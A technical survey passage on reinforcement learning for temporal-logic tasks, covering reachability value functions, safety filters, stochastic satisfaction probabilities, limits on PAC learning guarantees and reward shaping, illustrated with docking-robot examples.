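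For reach-avoid tasks, the error is on the cautious side. Hsu and colleagues derived discounted equations for these tasks in 2021, and a survey, *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), describes how such an equation can train a deep Q-network, a standard algorithm that stores its estimates in a neural network. A run that ends now scores the smaller of its two margins, which gives

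$$V(x) = (1-\gamma)\min\{r(x), q(x)\} + \gamma \min\bigl\{q(x),\ \max\{r(x),\ \max_a V(f(x,a))\}\bigr\}.$$

Suppose the target margin is 1 at the dock and −1 elsewhere, and the safety margin is always 1. The value when the dock is $k$ moves away is $2\gamma^k - 1$. At the start of the 20-move corridor, this is about −0.76 when $\gamma = 0.9$, although the robot can certainly reach the dock. The sign there is correct only if $\gamma$ is above about 0.966. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the robot would still walk to the dock, because the value rises with every move towards it, but the designer could not use the sign to determine whether the dock was reachable.

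El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, keep the sign intact. Instead of mixing the current margin with the future, they multiply each future margin by a positive discount. They work in continuous time, but in discrete steps the score of a reach task becomes the maximum of $\gamma^t r(x_t)$, which satisfies

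$$V(x) = \max\bigl\{r(x),\ \gamma \max_a V(f(x,a))\bigr\}.$$

Jason Choi and colleagues had already used a value function with this kind of discounting, but without a Bellman equation to learn from. El-Hajj and colleagues derive one, prove that it is a contraction, and report that its solutions closely match those of conventional reachability software in their numerical tests. They say that the same results hold for avoid tasks. Here are the values for the sliding robot at $\gamma = 0.9$:

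| Steps before the fall | True value | Fisac and colleagues' discounting | Sign-preserving discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −0.80 | −0.90 |
| 5 | −1 | −0.18 | −0.59 |
| 10 | −1 | 0.30 | −0.35 |
| 20 | −1 | 0.76 | −0.12 |

The sign is now correct in every row, but the values shrink towards 0. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a dock 200 moves away would have a value of less than one billionth, which no practical neural network could distinguish from 0. If there is no time limit, an unreachable dock has a value of exactly 0, because its negative margins shrink to 0. The designer should therefore count only strictly positive values as success, and still needs a discount factor close to 1 for long tasks.

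### Postponing the task forever

Even a perfect value function can lead to a useless policy, as it did for the undiscounted docking robot that kept waiting. A smaller example from So and colleagues has only two states, 0 and 1. On each step the agent chooses its next state, and the formula is F (in state 1). The agent can reach state 1 in one step from either state, so both actions always have a value of 1. An agent that picks an action with the highest value can therefore choose state 0 forever.

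Discounting removes the tie because waiting lowers the value, but it also favours a poor target nearby over a better one further away. Instead, So and colleagues keep the undiscounted value and use deadlines to break the tie.

Let $V_n(x)$ be the best score the agent can achieve if the until formula has to come true within $n$ steps. With no steps left, $V_0(x) = r(x)$. With more steps,

$$V_{n+1}(x) = \max\bigl\{r(x),\ \min\{q(x),\ \max_a V_n(f(x,a))\}\bigr\}.$$

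The agent finds the smallest $n$ for which $V_n$ equals the value without a deadline. It then acts as if it had exactly $n$ steps left and reduces this count by one on each step.

In the two-state example, let the target margin be 1 in state 1 and −1 in state 0. (The margin for state 0 is 0 in So et al., but their own definition counts a score of 0 as success.) From state 0, $V_0$ is −1 and $V_1$ is 1, so the deadline is one step. Staying in state 0 gives $V_0 = -1$ and moving to state 1 gives 1, so moving is now the only best action.

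So and colleagues describe two forms of this policy. The first tracks the lowest safety margin so far. If the robot has already passed the pit with a clearance of 0.2, its run can no longer score above 0.2, so this policy takes the first completion that achieves that score. The second uses only the current state to choose the best completion from there, and needs one extra bit of memory if another task follows. In their illustration, both achieve the best possible score from the start, but the first finishes in two steps, while the second takes four and ends at a state with a higher target margin.

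The method needs a best arrival time to exist, so the proof assumes that the margins take only finitely many values. If the target margin on arrival at step $t$ were $1 - 1/t$, waiting one more step would always be better. The proof also assumes a deterministic environment.

A patrol task, G (F a and F b), can have the same problem on every round. The agent can avoid it by visiting a and b in a fixed order, with a deadline for each leg, and starting again after the last leg.

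### Values for longer formulas

Solving the parts of a formula separately and taking the smallest value can give the wrong answer. This happens for F dock and G (not pit) if the only path to the dock leads through the pit and up a ramp. The robot can dock, and it can also stay safe forever by waiting, so both separate values are positive even though it cannot do both.

William Sharpless and colleagues found exact ways to break up such tasks, and Hirsch and colleagues restate two of them. For "reach the target and always stay safe", the algorithm proceeds as follows:

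1. Compute the value of G q, ignoring the target.
2. Replace the target margin with $\tilde r(x) = \min\{r(x),\ V_{\mathrm G}(x)\}$.
3. Solve an ordinary reach-avoid task with the new target margin.

After the replacement, a state counts as a target only if the robot can remain safe after reaching it. Hirsch and colleagues apply this to drug dosing, where a patient needs enough total exposure to a drug in the blood while its concentration in the kidneys stays below a toxic level. A reach-avoid policy meets its objective once the exposure is high enough, but the drug still in the blood continues to flow into the kidneys and can become toxic there later. The new target margin excludes states where this would happen.

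The other task is to reach two targets in either order. The new target margin is

$$\tilde r(x) = \max\bigl\{\min\{r_1(x), V_{\mathrm F r_2}(x)\},\ \min\{r_2(x), V_{\mathrm F r_1}(x)\}\bigr\},$$

where $V_{\mathrm F r_1}$ and $V_{\mathrm F r_2}$ are the values of reaching each target on its own. A state therefore counts as a target if the robot is at one place and can still reach the other. Suppose A is in an open hall and B is in a room whose door locks behind the robot. From the hall, each target is reachable on its own. At A the new margin is positive because B is still reachable, but at B it is negative because A is not. The new margin therefore sends the robot to A first.

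A more general rule covers formulas of the form q U φ, where φ may itself contain temporal operators. So and colleagues show that replacing φ with its value function does not change the best score. For the parcel task F (mailroom and F desk), the algorithm first computes the value of reaching the desk. It then solves a second reach task whose target margin is the smaller of the mailroom margin and that value. Each remaining part of the task has its own value function, whereas an automaton would track progress with states. This can take a lot of computation. If a robot has to visit $N$ places in any order, the method needs a value function for every non-empty set of places still to visit, which is 1,023 functions for ten places.

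Sharpless and colleagues extended the decomposition to a broad class of formulas. So and colleagues then proved that their policies are optimal for formulas built from the following pieces:

- statements about a single state
- p U φ, X φ and "p and φ", where p is about a single state and φ is already in the class
- G p, and G applied to one or more until formulas about single states
- "φ or ψ", where both are in the class

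F φ is included because it is an until formula. There is no general rule for "φ and ψ", but many such formulas have an equivalent form in the class. The parcel robot's recharge clause, G (low implies F charging), is also not written in an allowed form, but it is equivalent to

(G not low) or F (charging and X G (not low)) or (G F charging).

In other words, at least one of three conditions holds, each of which is in the class: the battery is never low, it is never low again after some visit to the charger, or the robot charges infinitely often.

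The formula G (p or F (a and F b)) is So and colleagues' example of one with no equivalent in the class. But it appears to split the same way, into (G p) or F (a and F b and X G p) or G (F a and F b), and each part has an equivalent in the class. Their class may therefore be wider than they claim, although the designer still has to find the right form.

Some decompositions fail if an opponent can interfere. Without an opponent, the robot can reach two targets by choosing the better order and following it. Hirsch and colleagues give a counterexample that works like a boat drifting between two islands. The wind, as the opponent, determines which island the boat reaches first, but the boat always reaches both. A plan that fixes the order can therefore fail. The formula for $\tilde r$ above still works because it allows either island to come first.

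*Exact Decomposition of Value Functions for Two-Player Games in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Hirsch, Sharpless and Herbert, 2026) adds a condition for longer chains of tasks against an opponent. Staying within the constraints for longer before starting the later task must never make the whole task easier. A deadline for visiting the remaining places satisfies this condition because any delay leaves less time. If the constraints change after the first target, the result requires that they do not become stricter.

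### Filtering another policy's actions

If a policy does its job well but sometimes takes dangerous actions, a safety filter can check each proposed action and replace it only when necessary. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, describe a filter based on the value of G q. The filter allows an action that leads to a state with a value of at least 0, and otherwise substitutes the action with the highest value.

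The value depends on how quickly the robot can react. In Wang and colleagues' example of a car on a race track, the safe area shrinks inwards from the edges as the car speeds up, because a faster car needs more room to stop or turn. A filter that measured only the distance to the edge would not account for this.

So and colleagues extend the filter to whole formulas. Their filter allows an action if the best robustness score still achievable, given everything that has happened so far, is at least 0. It can stop a robot from taking an action that would make its task impossible, even if the action is physically harmless.

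But the task can remain possible without ever being done. If the original policy always waits and the formula is F dock, the filter allows every wait because the robot could still dock later. So and colleagues prove that the filter guarantees satisfaction if every until operator has a deadline, or if the formula has no until operators. For a robot that has to dock within 50 steps, the filter intervenes as soon as another wait would make the robot miss the deadline.

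They demonstrate the filter in a grid world with two agents. The agents have to reach a worksite within 60 steps, collect their gear before entering, and eventually remain there. They also have to visit the wood and the saw repeatedly, get a key before passing through any doors, avoid walls, and stay exactly two cells apart. One agent's original policy only heads for coffee, or for tea in another run. With the filter for the full formula, both runs satisfy the task. With a filter for only the walls and the distance between the agents, the two policies block each other, and the agents stay safe but don't finish the task.

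They also tested a shorter formula on a small drone whose original policy only headed for the worksite. The run with the full filter succeeded, while the unfiltered policy and the one with a safety-only filter crashed or got stuck. These demonstrations show individual runs and give no success rates. Both formulas contain until or eventually operators without deadlines, so the result about deadlines does not cover them.

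Filters can cause jerky movement if the original policy keeps moving toward the boundary and the filter keeps correcting it. Rao and colleagues instead train one policy for both task and safety. Roughly, they cap the value of future reward at the safety value, so the policy stops optimising for reward when the safety value is the smaller of the two. The designer again has to put the two on a common scale, because the cap compares a reward total with a safety margin. Rao and colleagues report almost no safety violations in tests on simulated control tasks.

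A reach-avoid value does not count energy or other running costs, which are the subject of *Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

### When outcomes are random

In a deterministic environment, a policy with the highest robustness score satisfies the formula whenever possible. Randomness breaks this link. Suppose one policy scores +10 or −1 with equal probability, and another always scores +0.1. The gamble has a mean robustness of

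$$0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times (-1) = 4.5,$$

compared with 0.1 for the safe policy. But the gamble satisfies the formula only half the time, while the safe policy always satisfies it. An agent that maximises mean robustness picks the gamble because a large success makes up for a failure, which is the same problem that a sum of rewards can have. The scale of the margins also matters more here. If the designer limits every score to between −1 and 1, the gamble's mean falls to 0 and the safe policy wins.

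It might seem enough to replace the next state's value in a max-min equation with its average over random outcomes. The result is neither the mean robustness nor the satisfaction probability. Suppose the robot's safety margin is 1 now, and its next move leads with equal probability to a permanent margin of 10 or −1. The averaged equation for G q gives

$$\min\{1,\ 0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times (-1)\} = 1.$$

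The lowest margin of the whole run is 1 in half of runs and −1 in the rest, so its mean is 0 and the satisfaction probability is 0.5. The value function gives 1 instead, which makes the move look comfortably safe. The designer can calculate the mean correctly by adding the lowest margin so far to the state and using that margin as the reward when the run ends.

Hamilton–Jacobi methods often assume instead that an opponent chooses every disturbance from an allowed set. The gamble is then worth −1, so the safe policy has the higher value. This suits a designer who knows the limits of the disturbances and wants safety against every disturbance within them. But if the short route past the pit is the only way to the dock, the opponent always pushes the robot in, so the worst-case value is the same whether the robot slips on 10% of attempts or 90%.

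The satisfaction probability distinguishes these cases, and a deadline changes the docking robot's recursion for it only slightly. If $V_n(x)$ is the highest probability of docking within $n$ moves without entering the pit, then $V_0$ is 0 everywhere except at the dock, and outside the dock and the pit

$$V_n(x) = \max_a \sum_{x'} P(x' \mid x, a)\,V_{n-1}(x').$$

The best action can depend on the time left. With up to 19 moves left, the robot's best choice at the start is the short route, where it docks with probability 0.9. With 20 or more, it can take the safe corridor and dock with probability 1.

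Hoshino and Nakahira (2026), in *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis*, start from a different expression for this probability. For a run of up to $N$ steps, they write success as

$$\max_{k \le N}\ \mathbf 1[x_k \text{ is at the target}] \prod_{j=0}^{k} \mathbf 1[x_j \text{ is not forbidden}],$$

where each $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The product becomes 0 as soon as the robot enters a forbidden state, and the maximum is 1 if the robot reaches the target before that. The mean of this quantity is the satisfaction probability. Standard algorithms cannot use it directly, because it combines a maximum with a product instead of adding up rewards.

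Hoshino and Nakahira prove that an ordinary undiscounted return gives exactly the same probability. They add the time left to the state and make the robot stay wherever it first enters a target or forbidden state. They give a single reward of 1 at the final step if the robot is at the target. A run therefore collects 1 if it reaches the target in time without first entering a forbidden state, and 0 otherwise, so the expected return is the probability of success. This extends the reward for tasks with a fixed last step to reach-avoid tasks in which the robot may arrive early.

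Because the rewards are summed over time, standard deep reinforcement learning can estimate the probability in systems too large for a grid of states, which usually becomes impractical beyond four or five dimensions. In continuous time, the true probability also satisfies a differential equation. Hoshino and Nakahira first train on trajectories, then gradually add a penalty for violating this equation. Training on the equation alone can fail because an almost trivial function may nearly satisfy it everywhere without propagating information from the target into the rest of the state space. They tested the method on a one-dimensional problem and a drifting car with eight dimensions, including the time left. For the car, they report that the learned values agreed with simulated outcomes.

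An older experiment seems to favour robustness even when outcomes are random. *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning* (Jones, Aksaray and colleagues, 2015) uses signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL with numerical thresholds and time limits. In one example task, a robot must visit region A or B, and also region C or D, every four time units for 100 units. For one round, a trajectory through the centres of its regions has a robustness score of 0.3, while one that barely enters a region scores 0.05.

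Jones and colleagues trained Q-learning agents to maximise either the satisfaction probability or mean robustness. In two simulated navigation studies, the agents trained on robustness did better on both measures. They also point out that if no policy can satisfy a formula, maximising robustness still selects the policy that comes closest.

No policy can have a higher satisfaction probability than the one that maximises it, so the agents trained on probability must have fallen short of their optimum. Jones and colleagues observed the advantage of training on robustness in some cases when few training episodes were available, which suggests that robustness was easier to learn from because it gave graded feedback on failures. They also prove that the two objectives share a best policy in certain systems, but the gamble between +10 and −1 shows that they do not always share one.

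## What finite data can guarantee

The designer of the docking robot would like to know in advance how much training is enough to bring the policy's satisfaction probability close to the best possible. Some algorithms for discounted rewards have a similar guarantee. For most temporal-logic formulas, no algorithm can have one unless the designer knows something about the environment beforehand or changes the objective.

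The standard guarantee is called PAC, short for "probably approximately correct". The designer chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. After N steps of experience, the algorithm must, with probability at least 1 − δ, produce a policy whose value is within ε of the best possible. N can depend on ε, δ, the formula, and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, because the agent doesn't know them. One value of N must therefore work for every environment of a given size.

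Yang and colleagues proved in 2021 that an LTL formula has such a guarantee if and only if it is finitary, meaning that a fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether it is true. "Dock within 50 steps without entering the pit" is finitary, but F dock, G (not pit) and (not pit) U dock are not.

### Two buttons

The negative half of the proof uses two small environments, which we can describe as buildings. In each, the robot stands at a gate with two buttons and must press one on every step. Each press of the correct button lets the robot through to the dock with probability $p$, and each press of the wrong button drops it into a pit with probability $p$. Otherwise nothing happens, and the robot presses again. It can never leave the dock or the pit. The left button is correct in building 1 and the right button in building 2, and the buildings are otherwise identical.

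For the formula F dock, always pressing the correct button succeeds with probability 1, however small $p$ is, because the robot has unlimited time. A policy that presses left with probability $x$ docks with probability $x$ in building 1 and $1-x$ in building 2. Yang and colleagues show that the two probabilities also add up to 1 for policies with memory, so no policy can be within 0.1 of the best in both buildings.

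Until the robot has seen a button work, it has no evidence about which building it is in. The probability of seeing this at least once in $N$ presses is

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

With $p = 10^{-9}$ and a million presses, it is about 0.001. In all other cases the robot has to guess, so in at least one of the buildings it finds a nearly optimal policy only about half the time. To fail with probability at most δ in either building, it needs

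$$N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)},$$

which is about 1.6 billion presses for δ = 0.1. A designer who knew $p$ could plan for this. But N cannot depend on $p$, and for any fixed N there is a $p$ small enough to make the guarantee fail.

The result holds even if the algorithm can try any action in any state at will, so better exploration does not help. The robot could also keep pressing until something happens. This would reveal the correct button in both buildings, but the designer could not say in advance how long it would take, and if neither button worked, the robot would keep pressing forever.

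The same pair of buildings works for G (not pit), because the robot avoids the pit forever only if it docks. For other formulas, Yang and colleagues use a slightly larger pair with different labels. If a formula is not a guarantee formula, some behaviour, such as staying off the stairs, satisfies it, but the robot could still ruin the outcome at any time. If it is not a safety formula, some behaviour violates it, but the robot could still correct the outcome at any time. For example, a patrol robot that has stopped at A can always resume its rounds. In either case, the labels at the gate and behind one exit continue the current behaviour, and the labels behind the other exit reverse its outcome. The robot then satisfies the formula exactly when it reaches the right exit. Every formula that is not finitary falls under at least one of these cases.

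For finitary formulas, Yang and colleagues construct a suitable algorithm. An automaton determines within some number of steps $H$ whether the formula is satisfied, and gives a reward of 1 if it is. An existing algorithm for tasks of fixed length then learns from this reward. The number of samples it needs is polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, but can still be very large. For the docking robot, with 22 states, two actions, a 50-step limit and ε = 0.1, the largest term in the bound is about 60 billion, ignoring constants, logarithms and the size of the automaton. The bound is a worst case over all environments of that size, so the robot may learn much sooner, but the designer cannot tell from the bound when it has learned.

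### The experiments

Yang and colleagues also tested how $p$ affects existing methods. They ran all 15 combinations of five surrogate reward schemes and three learning algorithms (Q-learning, double Q-learning and SARSA) in two environments. One had the same structure as the two-button example, with $p$ between 0.1 and 0.001 and up to 100,000 training steps. The other was a grid world with trapping cells, where the agent's moves sometimes failed. They repeated each training run many times and measured how often the learned policy's satisfaction probability came within 0.1 of the best possible.

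For each value of $p$ in the two-button environment, this share rose from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve as training continued. The smaller $p$ was, the more training this rise took. The other methods and the grid world gave similar results. A designer who doesn't know $p$ therefore doesn't know which curve applies.

Yang and colleagues say the required training grows exponentially as $p$ falls, but their lower bound grows only in proportion to $1/p$. In the two-button experiment, they reduced $p$ by a constant factor from one setting to the next, so growth in proportion to $1/p$ would also look exponential across settings.

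### How discounting avoids the problem

Suppose the robot at the gate receives a reward of 1 when it docks, with a discount factor of 0.99. If $V$ is the value of always pressing the correct button, then

$$V = p + (1-p)\gamma V, \qquad\text{so}\qquad V = \frac{p}{1-\gamma(1-p)} \approx \frac{10^{-9}}{0.01} = 10^{-7}.$$

The wrong button is worth 0, which is so close to the correct button's value that a robot that guesses wrong still counts as nearly optimal, even though it always ends up in the pit. Discounting removes the difficulty by giving distant success almost no weight. If $p$ were 0.1, the correct button would be worth about 0.92 and the choice would matter, but the robot would then see a button work after about ten presses.

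Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) generalise this observation in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, proving that every uniformly continuous objective has a PAC guarantee. An objective is uniformly continuous if, for every tolerance, there is a number of steps $H$ such that any two trajectories with the same first $H$ steps have scores within that tolerance of each other. The algorithm ignores everything after step $H$, treats each possible history as a separate state, and solves the resulting fixed-length task. The number of histories grows exponentially with $H$, and this version of the guarantee requires only that the number of samples be finite, not polynomial.

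With rewards between 0 and 1, two trajectories that agree for $H$ steps can differ in discounted return by at most $\gamma^H/(1-\gamma)$. At a discount factor of 0.99, this is below 0.1 once $H$ reaches 688. A formula's score is either 0 or 1, so two scores within 1/2 of each other must be equal. A similar bound for a formula, with a tolerance of 1/2, would therefore require the first $H$ steps to settle whether the formula holds, which is the definition of finitary. F dock is not finitary because two trajectories can agree for any number of steps before one docks and the other never does.

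If a computer can also calculate the score to any desired accuracy, the objective is learnable with a bounded amount of computation as well. Yang and colleagues show this for discounted reward machines and for the two-discount surrogate reward of Bozkurt and colleagues. The guarantee for the surrogate holds with fixed discount factors and does not extend to the formula. For example, with discount factors of 0.99 and 0.99999, the surrogate gives the correct button a value of about $10^{-4}$, so a wrong guess still counts as nearly optimal.

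They also say that the same argument covers the 2018 scheme of Hahn and colleagues, which ends runs at random when the automaton accepts. This cannot be right if rewards are not discounted at each time step, because the correct button would then be worth 1 and the wrong one 0 for every positive $p$, just as with the formula itself.

### Small errors in a model

A designer might instead estimate the transition probabilities from data and calculate the best policy for the estimated model. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) calls an objective robust if the best policy for a sufficiently accurate model is always nearly optimal in the real environment. (This is unrelated to the robustness score of a trajectory.) Discounted return is robust, but even a simple safety formula may not be. Littman and colleagues found the first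 example, and Alur and colleagues give a modified version, which works as follows.

A robot stands on a solid ledge above a pit, and the formula is G (not pit). If the robot waits, it certainly stays on the ledge, and if it jumps, it certainly lands in the pit. Now suppose the estimated model wrongly gives waiting a $10^{-6}$ risk of falling on each step, and jumping a $10^{-6}$ chance of reaching a platform where the robot is safe forever.

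In the model, a robot that waits forever almost surely falls, so waiting has a satisfaction probability of 0. Jumping immediately has a probability of $10^{-6}$, the highest available, so the best policy for the model is to jump. In the real environment, this policy has a satisfaction probability of 0, while waiting has a probability of 1, and reducing the error to $10^{-12}$ doesn't help.

With a penalty of 1 for falling and a discount factor of 0.99, the same error makes waiting look worse by only about 0.0001. Jumping incurs a penalty of almost 1, so the robot waits.

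The probability of satisfying a safety formula can depend on whether another probability is exactly 0 or just very small, and a finite sample cannot show which. Alur and colleagues use this fact to prove that no algorithm has a PAC guarantee for all safety formulas. Suppose a robot can stand on either of two ledges, one solid and one that gives way with a tiny probability on each step. Both will probably hold throughout training, so the robot cannot tell which one will hold forever. Yang and colleagues proved a more precise theorem at about the same time, which shows which individual formulas have a guarantee.

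### Translating formulas into rewards

In the earlier docking examples, no single pit penalty gave the best policy in both buildings. Alur and colleagues prove that no discounted reward works in every environment, even for a task as simple as F dock and even if the reward can depend on the whole history. The designer has to choose the reward and the discount factor before knowing the transition probabilities.

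Suppose one door leads directly to the dock and another leads to a storeroom with no exit. A reward that works here must give the first door a higher return by some margin. Now let the first door fail once in a million attempts, and put a hatch in the storeroom that opens onto the dock with a tiny probability on each step. A robot in the storeroom now eventually docks with probability 1, compared with 0.999999 for the first door, so the storeroom is the better choice under the formula. But neither return changes much, because the first door rarely fails and discounting shrinks rewards far in the future to almost nothing. If the changes in probability are small enough compared with the original margin, the first door still has the higher return.

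Surrogate reward schemes also modify the environment, but the right settings depend on the unknown transition probabilities. Alur and colleagues prove that such constructions cannot turn every safety task into a discounted reward whose nearly optimal policies are always nearly optimal for the formula.

A long-run average reward doesn't discount the future. For F dock, a reward machine can give a reward of 1 on every step after the robot docks. A run in which the robot docks then has an average reward of 1, however late it docks, and any other run has an average of 0. The expected average is therefore the probability of satisfying F dock. Alur and colleagues give similar machines for all reachability and safety tasks. Since average rewards can express safety, average-reward objectives have no general PAC guarantee either.

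Tasks that require something to happen infinitely often are harder. Alur and colleagues prove that for the formula G F b, no single average-reward machine that reads only the labels can work in every environment. Such a machine would have to give a higher average when b is always true than when b is never true. But when b is true infinitely often but rarely, the average can be almost as low as when b is never true. A risky action that leads to frequent b can then have a higher average than a safe action that leads to rare b.

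*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* examines whether an average reward can work if the designer builds it for a particular set of states and actions. Such a reward still needs memory when, for example, a car must visit the petrol station exactly once. Every successful run ends with the car at home forever, so its average reward is the reward for staying at home. A car that never leaves home has the same average, so if successful policies have the highest average, this unsuccessful policy does too. This is true even if the designer knows the environment perfectly. A reward machine avoids the problem by tracking the number of visits and giving a reward of 1 for each step at home only after exactly one visit.

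The general translation also uses reward machines. For example, the designer of a patrol robot may know which transitions are possible but not their probabilities. The designer chooses a circuit through A and B that prescribes one action in each state of the environment combined with the automaton. The machine gives a reward of 1 for every step on which the robot follows the circuit. If the robot leaves the circuit after entering it, the machine gives no reward from then on. Without this rule, the robot could stand at A and collect the reward. Slow and fast circuits both have an average reward of 1 per step, so the robot has no reason to take a risk just to complete its rounds faster. In more complicated environments, the designer may need several circuits.

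If the designer doesn't know which transitions are possible, the machine keeps a record of those that have occurred and computes the circuits from it. When a new transition occurs, the machine disregards any earlier departure from the circuit, because that circuit may have been wrong. With 40 possible transitions, there are over a trillion possible records, so this version is useful mainly as a proof that a translation exists. The proof resolves a question that Alur and colleagues left open. It doesn't contradict their result about G F b, because the machine reads the robot's actual states and actions, not just the labels.

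### Learning in the limit

Under the translation, a policy within ε of the best average reward is also within ε of the best satisfaction probability. But average-reward learning has no PAC guarantee of finding such a policy. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* gives an algorithm with the weaker guarantee that its policy almost surely becomes optimal at some point and stays optimal.

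The algorithm works in rounds. In round $k$, it solves a discounted problem with

$$\gamma = 1-\frac{1}{k}, \qquad \varepsilon = \frac{1}{k}, \qquad \delta = \frac{1}{k^2}.$$

The failure probabilities have a finite sum, so the expected number of failed rounds is below 1.65. A finite environment has a fixed set of policies that depend only on the current state, which includes the state of the reward machine. Once the discount factor is high enough and the tolerance small enough, every policy in this set that is nearly optimal for the discounted problem also has the best long-run average reward. The algorithm therefore almost surely makes no mistakes after some round.

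The designer cannot tell when that round has come. Suppose the robot at the gate receives a reward of 1 for every step after docking. With $p = 10^{-9}$, the wrong button counts as nearly optimal until about round 1,000, and with $p = 10^{-12}$ until about round 10,000. Before then, the algorithm can meet its target in every round and still choose the wrong button.

### Ways to get a guarantee

The simplest solution is to add a deadline, which makes a task such as docking finitary. With a limit of 50 presses and $p = 10^{-9}$, even the correct button has only about a $5 \times 10^{-8}$ probability of docking, so a wrong guess barely lowers the probability of success. As with discounting, the deadline gives a guarantee by making very late success worthless. The designer has to choose a deadline that suits the task, and a longer one requires more data. In plain LTL, a long deadline also needs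 a long formula, although Yang and colleagues point out that some specification languages can express it more concisely.

Littman and colleagues proposed GLTL, a variant of LTL with random deadlines. Each temporal operator has a time window that closes with a fixed probability μ on each step, so the window lasts about 1/μ steps on average. The formula $F_\mu$ dock is true if the robot docks before the window closes. $G_\mu$ (not pit) is true if the robot avoids the pit until then, even if it falls in later. Yang and colleagues prove that GLTL has a PAC guarantee.

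The designer then has to choose μ. On the original short and long routes to the dock, a random window has the same effect as a discount factor of 1 − μ, so the robot takes the long route only if μ is below about 0.0055. A designer who chooses μ = 0.01 to make learning easier therefore sends the robot along the short route, past the edge of the pit. GLTL does let the designer choose a different μ for each operator, whereas an ordinary return usually has a single discount factor.

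Discounted LTL gives a trajectory a graded score instead of using a random window. In one version, F dock scores $\lambda^t$ if the robot first docks at step $t$, where λ is below 1, and G (not pit) scores $1-\lambda^t$ if it first enters the pit at step $t$. For a single operator, the score is close to the GLTL probability with μ = 1 − λ, but combined formulas can differ. Suppose a comes true at step 10 and b at step 20, with λ = 0.99. For "F a and F b", discounted LTL takes the lower of the two scores, about 0.82, while GLTL with two independent windows gives about 0.74. Events after step $H$ can change a discounted operator's score by at most $\lambda^H$, so these objectives are uniformly continuous and also have a PAC guarantee. The guarantee again applies to the new score, which counts a late success as partly a failure.

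Other methods keep the original formula but require knowledge of the environment. Yang and colleagues cite an algorithm by Tomáš Brázdil and colleagues that needs a lower bound on every nonzero transition probability. If every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.01, a robot that tries an action 688 times in the same state has less than a 0.1% chance of missing any particular outcome. With a lower bound of 0.001, this takes 6,905 tries. The designer may be able to read such a bound from a simulator's code, but for a real robot it is an assumption about rare events that training may never reveal. If the assumption is wrong, the guarantee no longer holds.

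A lower bound also doesn't ensure that learning is fast. Suppose the robot has to pass nine doors in a row, each opening with probability 0.1, and any failure sends it back to the start. On average, it gets through all nine only once in a billion attempts, although no individual probability is below 0.1.

The designer could also supply the environment's graph, which shows the possible transitions. This solves the original two-button example because the graph shows which button leads to the dock. But suppose each button can lead to either place. One leads to the dock with probability $2p$ and the pit with probability $p$, while the other has these probabilities reversed. The graph is now the same in both buildings, and the robot again needs around $1/p$ presses to learn anything.

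The designer therefore also needs to know some limit on how long the outcome takes to become clear. The guarantee for Jie Fu and Ufuk Topcu's method depends on the time until the environment reaches a steady state. Mateo Perez and colleagues use the "ε-recurrence time", which is roughly how long a policy's runs take to settle into the recurring behaviour that determines whether the formula is satisfied. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* notes that these methods need such information in advance. For the robot at the gate, this time is around $1/p$, so a designer who can bound it already knows roughly how small $p$ might be.

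A designer who knows none of this can ask for a best-effort bound. Pranav Ashok and colleagues developed a method for guarantee formulas such as F dock that runs for a chosen time and returns a policy and an ε. With the chosen confidence, the policy's satisfaction probability is within ε of the best achievable. But ε may be 1, and that bound is uninformative because any two probabilities differ by at most 1. The table compares the options.

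| Formula or objective | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Finitary LTL, such as docking within 50 steps | None about transition probabilities | PAC guarantee, with a polynomial number of samples |
| Any other LTL formula | None about transition probabilities | No PAC guarantee; learning in the limit in a finite environment |
| Guarantee formulas, such as F dock | A chosen time budget | A policy with an error bound, which may be 1 |
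| Any LTL formula | A known lower bound on non-zero transition probabilities | PAC guarantee that depends on this bound |
| Any LTL formula | A known limit on steady-state or recurrence time, and for some methods a known graph | PAC guarantee that depends on this limit |
| GLTL or discounted LTL | Chosen expiry probabilities or discount factors | PAC guarantee for the modified objective only |
| Discounted return, including surrogate rewards with a discount on every step | Chosen discount factors | PAC guarantee for the return only |

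## Learning when success is rare

An agent can learn almost nothing from a surrogate reward, even when exactly the right policy maximises it. If the task has an end, the reward stays at zero until the agent has satisfied the whole formula.

Suppose that a formula has five subgoals in a fixed order, and that an untrained robot completes each one by chance with probability 0.1 once it has completed those before it. It then completes all five in

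$$0.1^5 = 0.00001$$

of its runs, or once in 100,000. A sixth subgoal would make that once in a million. Until the first success every run has a return of 0, so a run that completed four subgoals looks no better than one in which the robot never moved.

With feedback after each subgoal, the robot would need far fewer runs. It would complete the first subgoal after about ten runs. If it then learned to do so reliably, it would need about ten more to complete the second, and about 50 for all five. Real learning is slower, but the runs needed for each subgoal would still add up instead of multiplying. The remedies below are all meant to provide some of this benefit, but several of them change which policy is best. None provides the finite-sample guarantee that most formulas lack.

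### Rewards for progress

Rewarding the robot for each subgoal, the obvious remedy for rare success, can favour a policy that never satisfies the formula. Suppose one policy always completes four of the five subgoals but never the fifth, while another completes all five in half of its runs and none in the rest. At one point per subgoal, the first policy averages 4 points and the second 2.5, even though the second satisfies the formula half the time.

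Potential-based shaping avoids this mistake. The designer gives each automaton state $b$ a number $\Phi(b)$, called its potential, and adds a reward of $\gamma\Phi(b') - \Phi(b)$ to each step that takes the automaton from $b$ to $b'$. Over $T$ steps, nearly all of these extra rewards cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\bigl[\gamma\Phi(b_{t+1}) - \Phi(b_t)\bigr] = \gamma^T\Phi(b_T) - \Phi(b_0).$$

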